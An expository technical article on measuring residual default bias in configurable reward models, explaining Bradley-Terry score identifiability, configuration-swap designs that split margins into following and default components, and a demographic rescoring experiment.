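# Measuring Residual Default Bias in Reward Models by Swapping the Configuration

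## Reward models that are told what to prefer

A reward model scores or ranks responses, and developers use its output to train other models or to select among their answers. Most open-ended requests have no single correct answer, but people can say which of two answers they prefer. A reward model learns from many such choices to produce a score that a training algorithm can use. Traditional reward models apply a single standard of quality, the one implicit in the choices they learned from. Some newer ones accept a written standard with the prompt, so one model can in principle reward short answers for one customer and long answers for another.

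A reward model may not follow the written standard. If it learned to favour long answers, it may still favour them when instructed to reward brevity. This kind of preference, which persists despite contrary instructions, is a residual default bias.

### How a reward model gets its scores

Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the usual training loop. The language model generates an answer to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty for drifting too far from the starting model limits the change. A developer can also use best-of-N sampling, which leaves the weights unchanged, samples several answers to the same prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. Both methods give users more of whatever raises the score, including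 traits nobody intended to reward.

The scores themselves usually come from pairwise comparisons. Annotators see two answers to one prompt and mark the better one. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, links those choices to scores in one line, where r stands for the score:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal scores give a probability of 50 percent, a lead of one point gives about 73 percent, and a lead of two points gives about 88 percent. Training adjusts the weights to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible, which raises the chosen answer's score relative to the rejected one's. The formula uses only the difference between the scores, so adding the same constant to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, and a score of 4 means little without another score to compare it with.

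A standard reward model is a language model with a small extra layer that converts its internal state at the end of the response into a single number. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) trained both these scalar models and generative reward models, which write a critique of the response and then score it based on that critique.

A judge is a language model prompted to give a score, a ranking or a pass/fail verdict on a response. It needs no preference training. Its standard for judging comes partly from the prompt and partly from its general training. It outputs text, often a single letter or grade, whereas a scalar model outputs a number on a continuous scale. Researchers use the term "reward model" loosely. *EVALUESTEER* (Ghate, Liu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes prompted judges from models fine-tuned on preference data but calls both "RM", so a finding about "reward models" may concern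 a chat model with a grading prompt.

Lambert's textbook reproduces one such prompt, from the chat benchmark MT-Bench. Its instructions to the judge are to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, and not to let the length or order of the responses influence the evaluation. The designers evidently expected the judge to have a preference for length or position and tried to prevent it with an instruction, but the prompt alone doesn't show whether this worked.

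### Configurations

The configuration is the text supplied with the prompt that states what should count as better. One of its several forms is a principle, a sentence or so about what makes a response good. Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) curated 200 principles by hand in *RewardAnything*, including "Favor responses using clear, concise language without any jargons."

A rubric breaks the standard into items, often with points attached. *Reward Design for Physical Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses a rubric for physics problems that gives up to two points for correctness, one for the physical principle, one for the unit and up to two for the reasoning.

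gpt-oss-safeguard is an open-weight model that classifies text under whatever policy the developer supplies. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* includes a safety policy on dangerous activities for teenagers, which forbids urging someone to try a viral challenge but permits explaining why the challenge is dangerous.

A user profile describes a person. Ghate and colleagues give the example of a user who prioritises family and favours a warm tone. A full profile in their benchmark contains about 200 statements of values and four of style.

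These texts differ considerably in length and scope, but they all tell the reward model what to prefer. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) treats constitutions (sets of general principles) and rubrics as the same mathematical object, a probability distribution over criteria. This distribution may be general or specific to a prompt. *PReMISE* (2026) makes the related point that changing the rubric changes what a judge measures, even when the judge itself stays the same.

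A judge can be given the configuration in its prompt, but a trained reward model has to learn how to use it. *SyRuP* (2026), a method for making language models follow system prompts (the standing instructions a developer gives a chat model), trains its reward model on examples that each contain a system prompt, a user request and two responses. The "better" response is the one that better satisfies that system prompt. The Bradley-Terry objective is unchanged, but each comparison now holds relative to the system prompt.

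Developers have practical reasons to want one model that serves many configurations. Yu and colleagues give the example of a customer service chatbot that needs brevity and a research assistant that needs detail. Under the traditional approach, each application requires its own preference data and training run, which is expensive. Moderation has the same problem, because some safety classifiers have built-in definitions of unsafe content and must be retrained when a definition changes. By contrast, OpenAI advertises that teams can test and update policies for gpt-oss-safeguard without changing the model. Developers can then share policies separately from models, as OpenAI did in *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026), which announced a set of policies in the form of prompts. However, according to the user guide, a traditional classifier trained on thousands of examples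 will probably do better on the task it was trained for.

Writing down what a reward model should prefer also lets people debate the assumptions behind it. In *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024) note that human annotators agree on only about 65 percent of two-way comparisons, and they link this to missing context. For example, the better answer to a medical question may depend on whether a doctor is asking. A reward model trained on such data without the context has to learn some mixture of the annotators' unstated assumptions.

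### Why accuracy does not settle the matter

A reward model's default is what it prefers when it receives no configuration. Yu and colleagues point out that most preference datasets record which answer won but not why, so a model may default to a stand-in for quality, such as length. Judges also acquire defaults from their general training. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) hypothesizes that safety training gives a judge such strong priors about severe, familiar harms that a policy stating otherwise barely changes its verdict.

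The ordinary test of a reward model uses pairs of responses in which one is known to be better, and counts how often the model scores that one higher. Adding a configuration to each pair can fail to show whether the model uses the configuration. Suppose the configuration asks for accuracy and courtesy, and the better response has both while the other has neither. A model that ignores the configuration will still pick the right response. If 90 of 100 test items are like this, and the other ten ask for the opposite of the default, a model that ignores every configuration still scores 90 percent.

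Preference Bench supplies a criterion with every pair, yet when Pitis and colleagues ran nine models on it with and without the criterion, no model's accuracy changed by more than 2.2 percentage points. The models may have ignored the criteria, or the criteria may have added no information. Pitis and colleagues think the second is more likely, because the pairs are mostly unambiguous even without a criterion. A high score on Preference Bench is therefore no evidence that a model uses the criterion.

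### The swap

A configuration that asks for the opposite of the default distinguishes the two explanations. The default is usually unknown in advance, so the practical course is to try both directions. A configuration swap scores the same material twice, changing only the configuration.

For example, a reward model might score two correct answers to the question "Why does bread dough rise?" The terse answer is a single sentence about yeast producing gas that the dough traps, and the detailed answer is four paragraphs on fermentation, gluten, temperature and the oven. One configuration specifies a preference for the shorter of two correct answers, and the other specifies a preference for the fuller explanation. Scoring each answer under each configuration gives four scores.

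| | Configuration asks for brevity | Configuration asks for detail |
|---|---|---|
| Terse answer | should be the higher score in this column | should be the lower score in this column |
| Detailed answer | should be the lower score in this column | should be the higher score in this column |

Comparing scores within a column shows which answer the model prefers under that configuration, and comparing them along a row shows how much the score of the same answer changes with the instruction. If the model ignores the configuration and favors longer answers, the detailed answer wins both columns by the same margin. This model would pass an ordinary test containing only the right-hand column. The detailed answer may also win both columns, but by much less when the configuration asks for brevity. In that case, the configuration has changed the scores without changing the winner, and simple algebra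 on the four scores can separate the part that changed from the part that stayed the same.

The design holds the response fixed while the configuration changes. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) applies the same logic to prompts that differ only in a demographic attribute. Because the response is the same, any difference in reward must come from the prompt. Comparing configurations also requires ruling out an effect of wording, since two texts that differ in meaning also differ in wording. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) found that rearranging a policy without changing its content was enough to flip some verdicts.

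The pair of configurations also has to reverse the correct answer. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) gave its judges a standard rubric, under which they choose the better or correct response, and a strict one, under which any material error in fact or in following instructions is grounds for rejection. The same response can be the right choice under both rubrics, so an unchanged verdict does not show that the judge fell back on a default. Pitis and colleagues constructed their data to avoid this problem. In one of their examples, the prompt requests an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. One criterion favours verified nutritional and historical facts, the other favours the economic effect on the food industry, and each of the two essays suits a different criterion. A model that ignores the criteria and always picks the same essay is right exactly half the time.

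Researchers have no common name for this test. Pitis and colleagues call it preference reversal. *PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses the term policy flips for cases where the same image passes under one safety policy and fails under another. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) uses rubric perturbation for reversing a criterion while the conversation and the response stay fixed, and labels the judge's verdict either a "desired flip" or "sticky". *LPG* (2026) deletes only the rule that the content violates, so that the correct verdict becomes "safe", and reports a counterfactual flip rate.

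"Steerability" is the most misleading of the names because it refers to two different quantities. Ghate and colleagues use it for how often a model picks the response that fits the user's profile. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* defines it as the share of items on which a judge's verdict changes between two policies. By that measure alone, a judge that changed its verdicts in the wrong direction would still look steerable.

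### Configurations the model has not met in training

A held-out configuration is one of a kind absent from the reward model's training. Held-out configurations matter because developers adopt configurable reward models to apply standards written after training. A model trained on thousands of comparisons about brevity and detail can learn that the word "concise" goes with the shorter answer. It will then pass the bread test but may still mishandle a configuration that asks for answers that admit uncertainty.

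To guard against this sort of shortcut, Song and colleagues shuffled the order of the policies and their labels when training their image classifier, so that it could not infer the answer from either. Their benchmark has one part with 16 policies from families used in training and another with 12 held-out policies, with 1,000 test items each. Yu and colleagues likewise drew 50 of their 200 principles specifically for their benchmark.

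Studies differ in how new their held-out configurations are. The 12 policies fall within the same seven risk categories as the rest of the benchmark, and the 50 principles come from the same five headings (content, structure, tone, logic and style) as the other 150. Pitis and colleagues kept their training and test prompts apart but used the same procedure to generate the criteria for both, and a new prompt under a familiar kind of criterion is a weaker test than a new kind of criterion. They also trained a model on criteria and scenarios and tested it with user profiles, a kind of configuration it had not been trained on. A default that disappears under familiar configurations can return under unfamiliar ones, so a test that stays close to the training material may understate the bias that a developer with an unusual standard would encounter.

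## What the four scores can and cannot identify

Let r(c, x, y) be the score that a reward model gives response y to prompt x under configuration c. In the bread example, x is the question about dough, A is the detailed answer and B is the terse one. Configuration cA specifies a fuller explanation and so favours A, while cB specifies brevity and so favours B. The swap gives four scores: r(cA, x, A), r(cA, x, B), r(cB, x, A) and r(cB, x, B). If the model was trained only on comparisons, some combinations of these scores have a definite meaning and others are arbitrary.

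### The constant that training leaves open

A constant added to every score leaves Bradley-Terry probabilities unchanged. In a configurable reward model the constant can differ between prompts and between configurations, because both responses in a training comparison share them. Take any quantity k(c, x) that depends on the configuration and the prompt but not on the response, and add it to every score:

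r′(c, x, y) = r(c, x, y) + k(c, x)

Subtracting one response's new score from the other's removes k:

r′(c, x, A) − r′(c, x, B) = r(c, x, A) − r(c, x, B)

For each comparison, both versions of the reward model give the same probability, so they have the same training loss. Collecting more comparisons of this kind cannot show which version is right.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) states this for constants that depend on the prompt and calls it a well-known under-specification. It also proves that two reward functions that differ only by such a constant lead to the same optimal policy in reinforcement learning with a drift penalty, so developers rarely need to consider it. The constant doesn't affect best-of-N sampling either, because that method compares answers to one prompt under one configuration. It does matter when someone interprets the raw scores, because the zero level of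 a reward model is arbitrary for each prompt, as Zhao (2026) points out in *From Approximation to Emergence*.

A reward delta compares scores across two configurations, and there the constant does not cancel. Suppose the bread answers receive these scores:

| | Asks for detail | Asks for brevity | Reward delta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed answer | 4.0 | 2.0 | +2.0 |
| Terse answer | 1.0 | 3.0 | −2.0 |

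Each answer scores higher when the configuration favours it. Adding 5 to both scores in the first column changes the deltas to +7.0 and +3.0, so the terse answer appears to benefit from a request for detail. The model still makes the same predictions about which answer a user would choose.

The change in a fixed response's score may therefore come entirely from the part of the score that does not depend on the response. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* similarly argues that a gap between the average rewards under two prompts that differ in a demographic attribute can reflect a difference in reward scale. To avoid this, it scores both sets of responses under the same prompt, after swapping the demographic words in one set to match that prompt.

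Some training recipes do fix the constant. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) combined several reward models by taking, for example, the lowest of their scores, which is meaningless if each model has its own constant. It therefore added a small penalty on the squared sum of the two scores in each training pair, which pushes the pair's average towards zero. *ToolRM* (2025), a reward model for tool calls, and *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026), which trains one for mathematical reasoning, use the same kind of penalty. *BaseReward* (2025) tried it at weights up to 0.1 and left it out of the default recipe. Anyone interpreting a delta has to know which recipe the model was trained with.

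If the penalty worked perfectly on a pair under both configurations, the two scores in each column would be equal and opposite, each half the margin in size, and the delta of a single response would depend only on margins. In practice the penalty is weak and is applied to training pairs, so the scores for a new pair will be only roughly equal and opposite. The penalty also sets the zero by convention, so the scores cannot show whether a user would find both responses worse under a given configuration.

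Comparisons across configurations could supply that evidence. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) argue in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that the theory does not restrict comparisons to responses to the same prompt. If annotators also judged whether the terse answer serves a user who wants brevity better than the detailed answer serves a user who wants detail, their choices would constrain the difference between k(cA, x) and k(cB, x). A judge that grades on a written scale is a different case, because its scores do not come from Bradley-Terry training and a two-point change can at least be interpreted using the scale's wording.

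For a model trained only on comparisons within a configuration, the useful quantity is the difference between two deltas:

[r(cA, x, A) − r(cB, x, A)] − [r(cA, x, B) − r(cB, x, B)]

Both brackets contain k(cA, x) − k(cB, x), so the subtraction removes it. In the bread example, the difference is 4.0 both before and after the shift.

### The following and default components

The same four scores can be grouped by configuration. The margin is A's score minus B's score, and each configuration has one:

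mA = r(cA, x, A) − r(cA, x, B)

mB = r(cB, x, A) − r(cB, x, B)

A model that follows both configurations has a positive mA and a negative mB. Half the difference between the margins is the following component, s, and half their sum is the default component, d:

s = (mA − mB) / 2

d = (mA + mB) / 2

Rearranging gives mA = d + s and mB = d − s. The default component, d, is the part of A's lead that is the same under both configurations. The following component, s, is the amount that configuration A adds to that lead and configuration B subtracts from it. If the model ignores the configuration, s is zero and both margins equal d.

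The four scores form a two-by-two factorial design, an experiment with two factors (here response and configuration) at two levels each. In this design, d is the main effect of the response, meaning A's average lead over B across the two configurations, and s is the interaction, which measures how far that lead depends on the configuration. These formulas are standard for the design and are not a new result about reward models. The four scores also give an overall mean and a main effect of configuration, which is the average of the two deltas. The mean and the configuration effect both change with k, so comparison training determines only s and d.

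### When the ranking reverses

The model ranks the pair correctly under both configurations when mA is above zero and mB is below zero. Substituting the two components turns this into d + s > 0 and d − s < 0. The first inequality says that s is greater than −d, and the second that s is greater than d. Both hold exactly when

s > |d|

Each step works in both directions, so the condition is necessary as well as sufficient. To be right under both configurations, the model must follow the configuration by more than the size of its default (s > |d|), whichever response the default favours. If |d| is greater than |s|, the same response wins under both configurations, and the model is right under only one. If s is less than −|d|, the winner changes in the wrong direction, and the model is wrong under both.

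Two sets of margins show how close success and failure can look:

| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Margin when the configuration asks for detail (mA) | +3.0 | +3.0 |
| Margin when it asks for brevity (mB) | −1.0 | +0.4 |
| Following component (s) | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| Default component (d) | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| Winner when it asks for brevity | Terse answer | Detailed answer |

The first model has a default in favour of the detailed answer, but the configuration overcomes it. The second model also responds to the request for brevity, since the detailed answer's lead shrinks from 3.0 to 0.4. With that lead, the model still predicts a probability of about 60 percent that a user who asked for brevity will prefer four paragraphs. Best-of-N sampling between the two answers would always return the four paragraphs.

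The second model's margins would arise if it scored the detailed and terse answers 4.0 and 1.0 under the request for detail, and 2.7 and 2.3 under the request for brevity. The detailed answer's delta would then be +1.3 and the terse answer's −1.3. Because each answer scores higher under the configuration that favours it, someone who looked only at the deltas would conclude that the model follows instructions.

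A large delta can't rule out a larger default. If the first model scored the detailed answer 10 points higher under both configurations, neither answer's delta would change and s would stay at 2.0, but d would rise from 1.0 to 11.0, and the detailed answer would win by 13 points under one configuration and 9 under the other. The same addition is possible with deltas of any size. The deltas for both answers together determine only s, and the delta for a single answer doesn't determine even s unless the constant is fixed. This limits what studies that rescore one fixed answer can show about residual defaults.

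### What the default component contains

A may deserve some of its lead, so d may not measure only the model's bias. Suppose the terse bread answer says that yeast produces oxygen. A good reward model should then favour the detailed answer somewhat more under both configurations than it would if both answers were correct, because a request for brevity does not excuse the error.

The configurations may also differ in strength. "Prefer the fuller explanation, even at great length" is a stronger instruction than "other things being equal, prefer the shorter answer". A model that applies both correctly will shift its scores more under the first, so its two margins will not be equal and opposite.

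A simple additive model shows how these causes combine. Let q be the quality difference that should count under either configuration and b the model's unwarranted preference, both in A's favour. Let fA and fB be the distances that the two configurations move the margin, each towards the response it favours. Then:

mA = q + b + fA

mB = q + b − fB

d = q + b + (fA − fB) / 2

The first model's margins of +3.0 and −1.0 fit at least three different explanations:

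| Explanation | q | b | fA | fB | Margin with no configuration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The detailed answer is better | 1.0 | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| The model favours length | 0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| The request for detail has more effect | 0 | 0 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0 |

Only the second row is a bias in the ordinary sense. The third may be a fault, depending on whether the request for detail really was stronger. All three rows give the same four scores, up to the constants, so no calculation on those scores can distinguish them.

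These ambiguities also affect full reversal, where opposite configurations produce margins of equal size and opposite sign. At full reversal, d is zero, and the gap to full reversal, mA + mB, is 2d. Full reversal is the right target only if the configurations are equally strong and the two responses are equally good in every respect that both configurations value. If the terse answer contains the error about oxygen, a model that reverses fully has either failed to penalise the error or offset the penalty with something else.

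The preference-reversal data from Pitis and colleagues illustrate the difference between reversing and reversing fully. The labels determine the signs of the correct margins but not their sizes. A model with margins of +3.0 and −1.0 is correct on both comparisons in a pair, and the labels give no basis for requiring −3.0 instead of −1.0.

Full reversal also assumes that equal score differences mean the same thing anywhere on the scale. Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model needs only to rank responses correctly to choose the best one, so any transformation that preserves the order is acceptable. Suppose the detailed and terse answers score 3 and 1 under the request for detail, and 0 and 2 under the request for brevity. The margins are +2 and −2, and d is zero. Squaring the scores keeps every ranking but changes the margins to +8 and −4, so d becomes 2. The condition s > |d| holds both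 before and after squaring because it depends only on which response wins. The sizes of s and d change, however, which matters for the choice between margins and rankings.

### Measurements that separate the parts

Scoring the pair a third time, with no configuration, gives a baseline margin m0. If the additive model holds, m0 equals q + b, and the two pushes are mA − m0 and m0 − mB. As the last column of the table shows, a baseline of 0 points to the third explanation and a baseline of 1.0 points to one of the other two. The baseline cannot distinguish a better answer from a favoured one, because it gives only the sum of q and b.

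Even this much depends on what a reward model does when nobody has told it what to prefer. Pitis and colleagues analyse an idealised case in which the margin without a context is an average of the margins under the possible contexts, weighted by how likely each context is given the prompt. If the only possibilities are the two configurations, and p is the probability that the user wants detail, then:

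m0 = p × mA + (1 − p) × mB

With margins of +3.0 and −1.0, an even chance gives a baseline of 1.0, the same as d. If the prompt suggests that three in four users want brevity, the baseline is 0. A baseline of 0 is therefore consistent with both unequal configurations and a sensible guess about who asks why bread rises. Pitis and colleagues note that standard preference training does not follow this averaging rule, so the formula is a reason not to treat the baseline as neutral, but it should not be used as a correction. A model always trained with a configuration may also behave oddly without one.

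One terse answer and one detailed answer differ in many ways besides length, such as accuracy, wording and the choice of examples. An experimenter can write five of each, score them all under both configurations, and average d over the 25 pairs. Peculiarities of single answers then tend to cancel, leaving the lead that detailed answers have in general. That lead may still be justified, since longer explanations may be more complete on average. If each terse answer states the same facts as its detailed partner, less of the lead can come from quality.

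The direct way to separate q from b is to find out what the margins should be. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a margin is the log-odds of choosing A over B, ln(P(A)/P(B)). Suppose 95 percent of people who want detail choose the detailed answer, and 73 percent of people who want brevity choose the terse one. Their margins are +2.9 and −1.0, almost identical to the first model's. On this evidence, people share the model's default component of 1.0, and it would be a mistake to call it a residual default bias. If instead 88 percent of each group chose the answer in their preferred style, their margins would be about +2.0 and −2.0, and the model's default would have no counterpart in human judgement.

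Such estimates need many people per item. With 20 annotators, the difference between 19 and 18 choosing the same answer changes the estimated margin by 0.7. Most preference datasets have far fewer judgements per pair, and a single binary choice gives only the direction of a preference. In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) try to recover strength from other signals, such as how quickly an annotator decided or how much annotators agreed. Because some annotators are faster than others, their method compares response times only within groups, such as one annotator's judgements. It then trains the reward model to give larger score differences to comparisons with stronger signals. On synthetic data with simulated response times, it matched the performance of an ordinary Bradley-Terry model while using only 61 to 83 percent as many comparisons.

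That kind of ranking can at best recover values up to a linear transformation, so the human scale and the model's scale may differ by an unknown factor. The ratio d/s does not depend on that factor, and it is 0.5 for the first model and about 1.3 for the second. If the human ratio is 0.5, the second model's ratio is too high, but the ratio alone does not show whether the model's default is too strong or it follows the configuration too weakly.

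### Why human choices are an imperfect standard

Human margins have their own version of the problem. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, models a person choosing between two options with the formula

log-odds = η + β × Δ

Here Δ is the difference in value that the person would find after full deliberation. The multiplier β, which cannot be negative, represents attention. When β is zero, Δ has no influence on the choice. The last term, η, is a default, a pull towards one option regardless of its value. It might come from the order of presentation or an eye-catching format.

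Xing proves that comparison data alone cannot separate the difference in value (Δ), attention (β) and the default (η). For example, 73 percent of people chose the terse answer, a log-odds of 1.0 in its favour, and at least four explanations fit this result. The terse answer may be better by 1.0, with full attention and no default. It may be better by 4.0, with people noticing only a quarter of the difference and no default. The answers may be equally good, with a default of 1.0 towards whatever is quick to read. The detailed answer may be better by 1.0, with full attention and a default of 2.0 against it. In general, for any set of values and any attention levels, setting η to the observed log-odds minus β × Δ reproduces the data exactly. Collecting more comparisons of the same kind, using a larger reward model or adding a Bayesian prior cannot by itself resolve this.

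Assuming there are no defaults does not identify the values either. If β can differ from pair to pair, any set of values that agrees with the majority on every pair will still fit.

The proposition concerns passively recorded human choices, so it does not show that a configuration swap on a reward model must fail. In a swap, the experimenter deliberately changes the configuration and reads the model's scores directly, so s and d are known exactly for a given pair. The proposition's arithmetic still applies within d, where any assumed quality difference can be offset by an opposite bias.

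The proposition matters more for the human margins, which are the standard of comparison. If annotators lean towards long answers regardless of what the configuration asks, their margins include that lean, and a reward model with the same lean will appear unbiased when compared with them. Xing shows that Bradley-Terry training can learn such a default without any loss of fit. When each response has a fixed amount of unearned appeal, the fitted score is the attended value plus that appeal. The resulting reward model could predict new human choices very well and still be biased. Agreement with human margins therefore shows that the reward model shares a default with people, but not that people would endorse that default on reflection.

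Evidence other than the choices themselves can narrow the possibilities. Xing reanalysed an experiment in which 25 participants made 31,854 decisions about which of two rotated bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenters had set the angles, so the true difference was known. A single choice carried 0.33 bits of information about which bar was closer but only 0.0001 bits about the size of the difference. Response time carried 0.035 bits about the size, and average times fell from 2.2 seconds on ties to 1.4 seconds at the largest difference. Participants also differed sixfold in how strongly the same difference affected their choices. Each extra second spent looking at one bar rather than the other was associated with an increase of 0.91 in the log-odds of choosing it. This is roughly what a default would produce, but people may also look longer at the option they are about to choose.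 Judging angles is very different from judging essays, and Xing presents the result as a reason for annotation platforms to release decision times, which they typically record.

An oracle, a scoring rule that the experimenter defines in advance, avoids human defaults altogether. For the bread answers, it might award one point for each correct cause under both configurations, and deduct one point for every full 50 words under the brevity configuration. A 200-word answer with four correct causes then scores 4 under the detail configuration and 0 under the brevity configuration, while a single sentence with one correct cause scores 1 under both. The correct margins are +3 and −1, so the correct default component is 1, and a reward model whose margin reversed fully would be wrong. But the experimenter decides what counts as quality, so a developer whose users would weigh length and coverage differently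 learns little from a reward model's agreement with the oracle.

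## Experiments that rescore one fixed response

In the simplest swap, an experimenter scores a single response under two inputs that differ in a few words and subtracts one score from the other. This difference, called a reward delta, still includes the constant that comparison training does not determine.

### One answer under two demographic prompts

The most literal experiment of this kind is in an appendix to *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*. It changes the person in the prompt instead of a configuration. Its prompts come in pairs that differ only in race (black or white) or gender (female or male), such as a request for cooking instructions from a black user and from a white user. The experiment used 1,737 pairs labeled "invariant", meaning that both versions should get the same advice. About half came from a collection of health questions.

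A small language model wrote 16 responses to each prompt. The experimenters kept only the responses that would not change under a fixed list of word swaps, such as "he" for "she" and "white" for "black". They then used Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, an open scalar reward model trained on pairwise comparisons, to score each response under both versions of its prompt. A positive change in the table means a higher score under the white or male prompt.

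| | Race | Gender |
|---|---|---|
| Mean change in score | +0.243 | +0.236 |
| Mean size of the change, ignoring its sign | 0.508 | 0.437 |
| Comparisons in which the white or male prompt gave the higher score | 69.0% | 73.8% |
| Mean change for responses written to the white or male prompt | +0.331 | +0.379 |
| Mean change for responses written to the black or female prompt | +0.153 | +0.088 |

The typical change is about twice the mean change because many scores moved in the opposite direction. Some of this movement may occur with any change of wording. Swapping a word with no social meaning would show how much, but the experiment did not do this.

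### The shared shift and the own-prompt bonus

Responses written to white prompts gain 0.331 from the white prompt, and responses written to black prompts gain 0.153. The average of the two is 0.242, and each lies 0.089 away from it:

0.331 = 0.242 + 0.089

0.153 = 0.242 − 0.089

The first part, 0.242, is a shift that both sets of responses share. The paper calls the second part, 0.089, an own-prompt bonus because each response gets it under the prompt it was written for. For gender, the shift is 0.234 and the bonus is 0.146.

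Comparison training determines only the bonus. Lowering every score under the white prompts by 0.242 would not change the training loss, but it would change the gains to +0.089 and −0.089 and remove the apparent preference for white prompts.

The bonus is the average following component, s, when configuration A is the white prompt and response A is a response written for it. If two responses are otherwise equally good, the one written for the white prompt has a predicted 52 percent chance of being preferred under that prompt and a 48 percent chance under the black prompt. For gender, the predicted chances are 54 and 46 percent. The effects are small but appear even in text without demographic words. The filter also removed the most openly tailored responses, so the bonus across all responses is probably larger.

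One weakness is that the constants cancel exactly only within a pair of prompts. If responses to white prompts passed the filter more often in pairs with a large constant, the bonus would include some of the shift. Judging by the overall means, about half of the retained responses came from each side, so a large error is less likely but still possible. Calculating the bonus for each pair before averaging would remove the problem.

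Like all reward deltas, these changes do not determine the default component, d. Elsewhere the paper compares the two sets of responses under the same prompt, after adjusting the demographic words. Before reinforcement learning, their score distributions were nearly the same, so neither set scored much higher on average.

Training does not determine the shared shift, but the released model still has it, and it matters to anyone who compares scores across prompts. Suppose a developer keeps every response in a dataset that scores above a fixed threshold, and the same answer appears under both versions of a prompt. The copy under the white prompt scores about 0.24 higher on average, so it passes more often.

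In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) studied this kind of selection with the same Skywork model and several others. They kept the top-scoring 30 percent of responses to 378 prompts and checked the selection against human ratings. They then repeated the selection after subtracting the model's average score for each prompt, estimated from twelve separately generated responses. With the Skywork model, this lowered the mean helpfulness of the selected responses by 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4. The prompt averages were therefore informative, even though pairwise training does not determine them. Each average combines any arbitrary constant with the quality of typical answers to the prompt, so the result does not show that a shift between two demographic versions is justified.

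### The same arithmetic with the opposite target

A demographic swap on an invariant pair tests invariance, so the correct following component, s, is zero. A configuration swap should change the preference, which requires s to exceed the size of the default. A reward model that ignored the changed words would get a perfect result on the first test and fail the second. An s of 0.089 is too large for a request for cooking instructions, but for the bread answers it would be too small to overcome any default above 0.089.

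In 379 of the full dataset's 2,582 pairs, the correct answer depends on the demographic attribute, as when one prompt asks for notable female filmmakers and the other for male ones. These pairs are closer to a configuration swap, because a list of women should score higher under the first prompt than under the second. The rescoring experiment left them out, so it shows that the reward model reacts to the attribute when it should not, but it does not test whether the model reacts strongly enough when the attribute matters.

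For another 466 pairs, either treatment is acceptable, so s has no single correct value. A language model assigned all these labels under a policy developed with domain experts. The paper acknowledges that the labels rest on contestable judgements about when demographic context should matter. A configuration swap depends less on such judgements because the configuration specifies what should count as better.

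### Remedies that score responses under both prompts

The paper builds new training rewards from cross-scoring, which scores a response under both its own prompt and the other version of that prompt. The simplest of these rewards, reward symmetrization, averages the two scores, so a response that does well only under its own prompt gets a lower reward. For a response to the female prompt, the procedure takes the score under that prompt, then rewrites the response to refer to a man ("She can call tomorrow" becomes "He can call tomorrow") and scores the result under the male prompt.

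However, averaging doesn't penalise the gap itself between the two scores. A response with scores of 10 and 2 averages 6 and beats a response that scores 5 under both prompts. The average equals the response's score under its own prompt plus half the change under the other prompt, so a gap lowers the average if the score falls under the other prompt but raises it if the score rises.

For two responses that need no rewriting, the difference between their averaged scores is half the sum of their two margins, which is d. Averaging therefore removes the configuration-following component and keeps all of the default component.

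Averaging the reward over both prompts suits an invariance target, but it still rewards anything the reward model favours under both. Models trained with the averaged reward added whole paragraphs of unsolicited demographic commentary, and the paper's hypothesis is that such commentary scores well under both prompts. The average would be counterproductive as a training reward for a configurable model, since it discards the part of the score that responds to the configuration.

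A second remedy compares both sets of responses under the same prompt. Under the female prompt, it rewrites the responses to the male prompt to refer to a woman, then subtracts their mean score from the mean score of the responses to the female prompt. It does the reverse under the male prompt. The constants cancel in each subtraction, and the penalty is half the sum of the two squared differences.

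If no rewriting is needed, the gaps can be expressed with the same two components, now averaged over responses. Let A stand for the responses to the first prompt and B for the responses to the second. A's lead under the first prompt is d + s, and B's lead under the second is s − d. The penalty is therefore:

½ × [(s + d)² + (s − d)²] = s² + d²

The penalty is zero only when the two sets of responses have equal mean scores under each prompt. Unlike averaging, it penalises responses for being tailored to their own prompt, and it also penalises one set for being better under both prompts. Because it compares only means, two sets could give different advice and still incur no penalty.

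Both remedies depend on the rewriting rules, which replace whole words and leave names alone. One sample answer in the paper directs a black user to "Black-led financial institutions, nonprofits, and churches". The rules would change this to white-led ones, and a low score could then reflect the strange advice as much as any reaction to the prompt. Configuration swaps avoid this problem because they can use the same unedited response with a request for brevity and a request for detail.

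### Related designs

Few experiments appear to rescore a fixed response under a changed system prompt or principle and report the change in a scalar score. Studies that change a rule and judge a single response more often record a pass/fail verdict.

The closest scalar experiment is again by Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, who changed the user's request. They rescored responses to 519 prompts, each under four unrelated prompts, three related tasks and three paraphrases of the original. The Skywork model's scores fell by an average of 3.16 standard deviations under unrelated prompts and 2.16 under related tasks. Differences between paraphrases accounted for only about 3 percent of the variance in scores. *RewardVerse* (2026) also checked the stability of a video reward model, using three paraphrased instructions and 48 fixed videos.

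The Skywork scores clearly depend on what the prompt asks for, and much less on its phrasing. But recognising an answer to the wrong question is easier than following a stated preference between two good answers. A reward model could spot every answer to the wrong question and still score four paragraphs on bread above one sentence when the configuration asks for one sentence.

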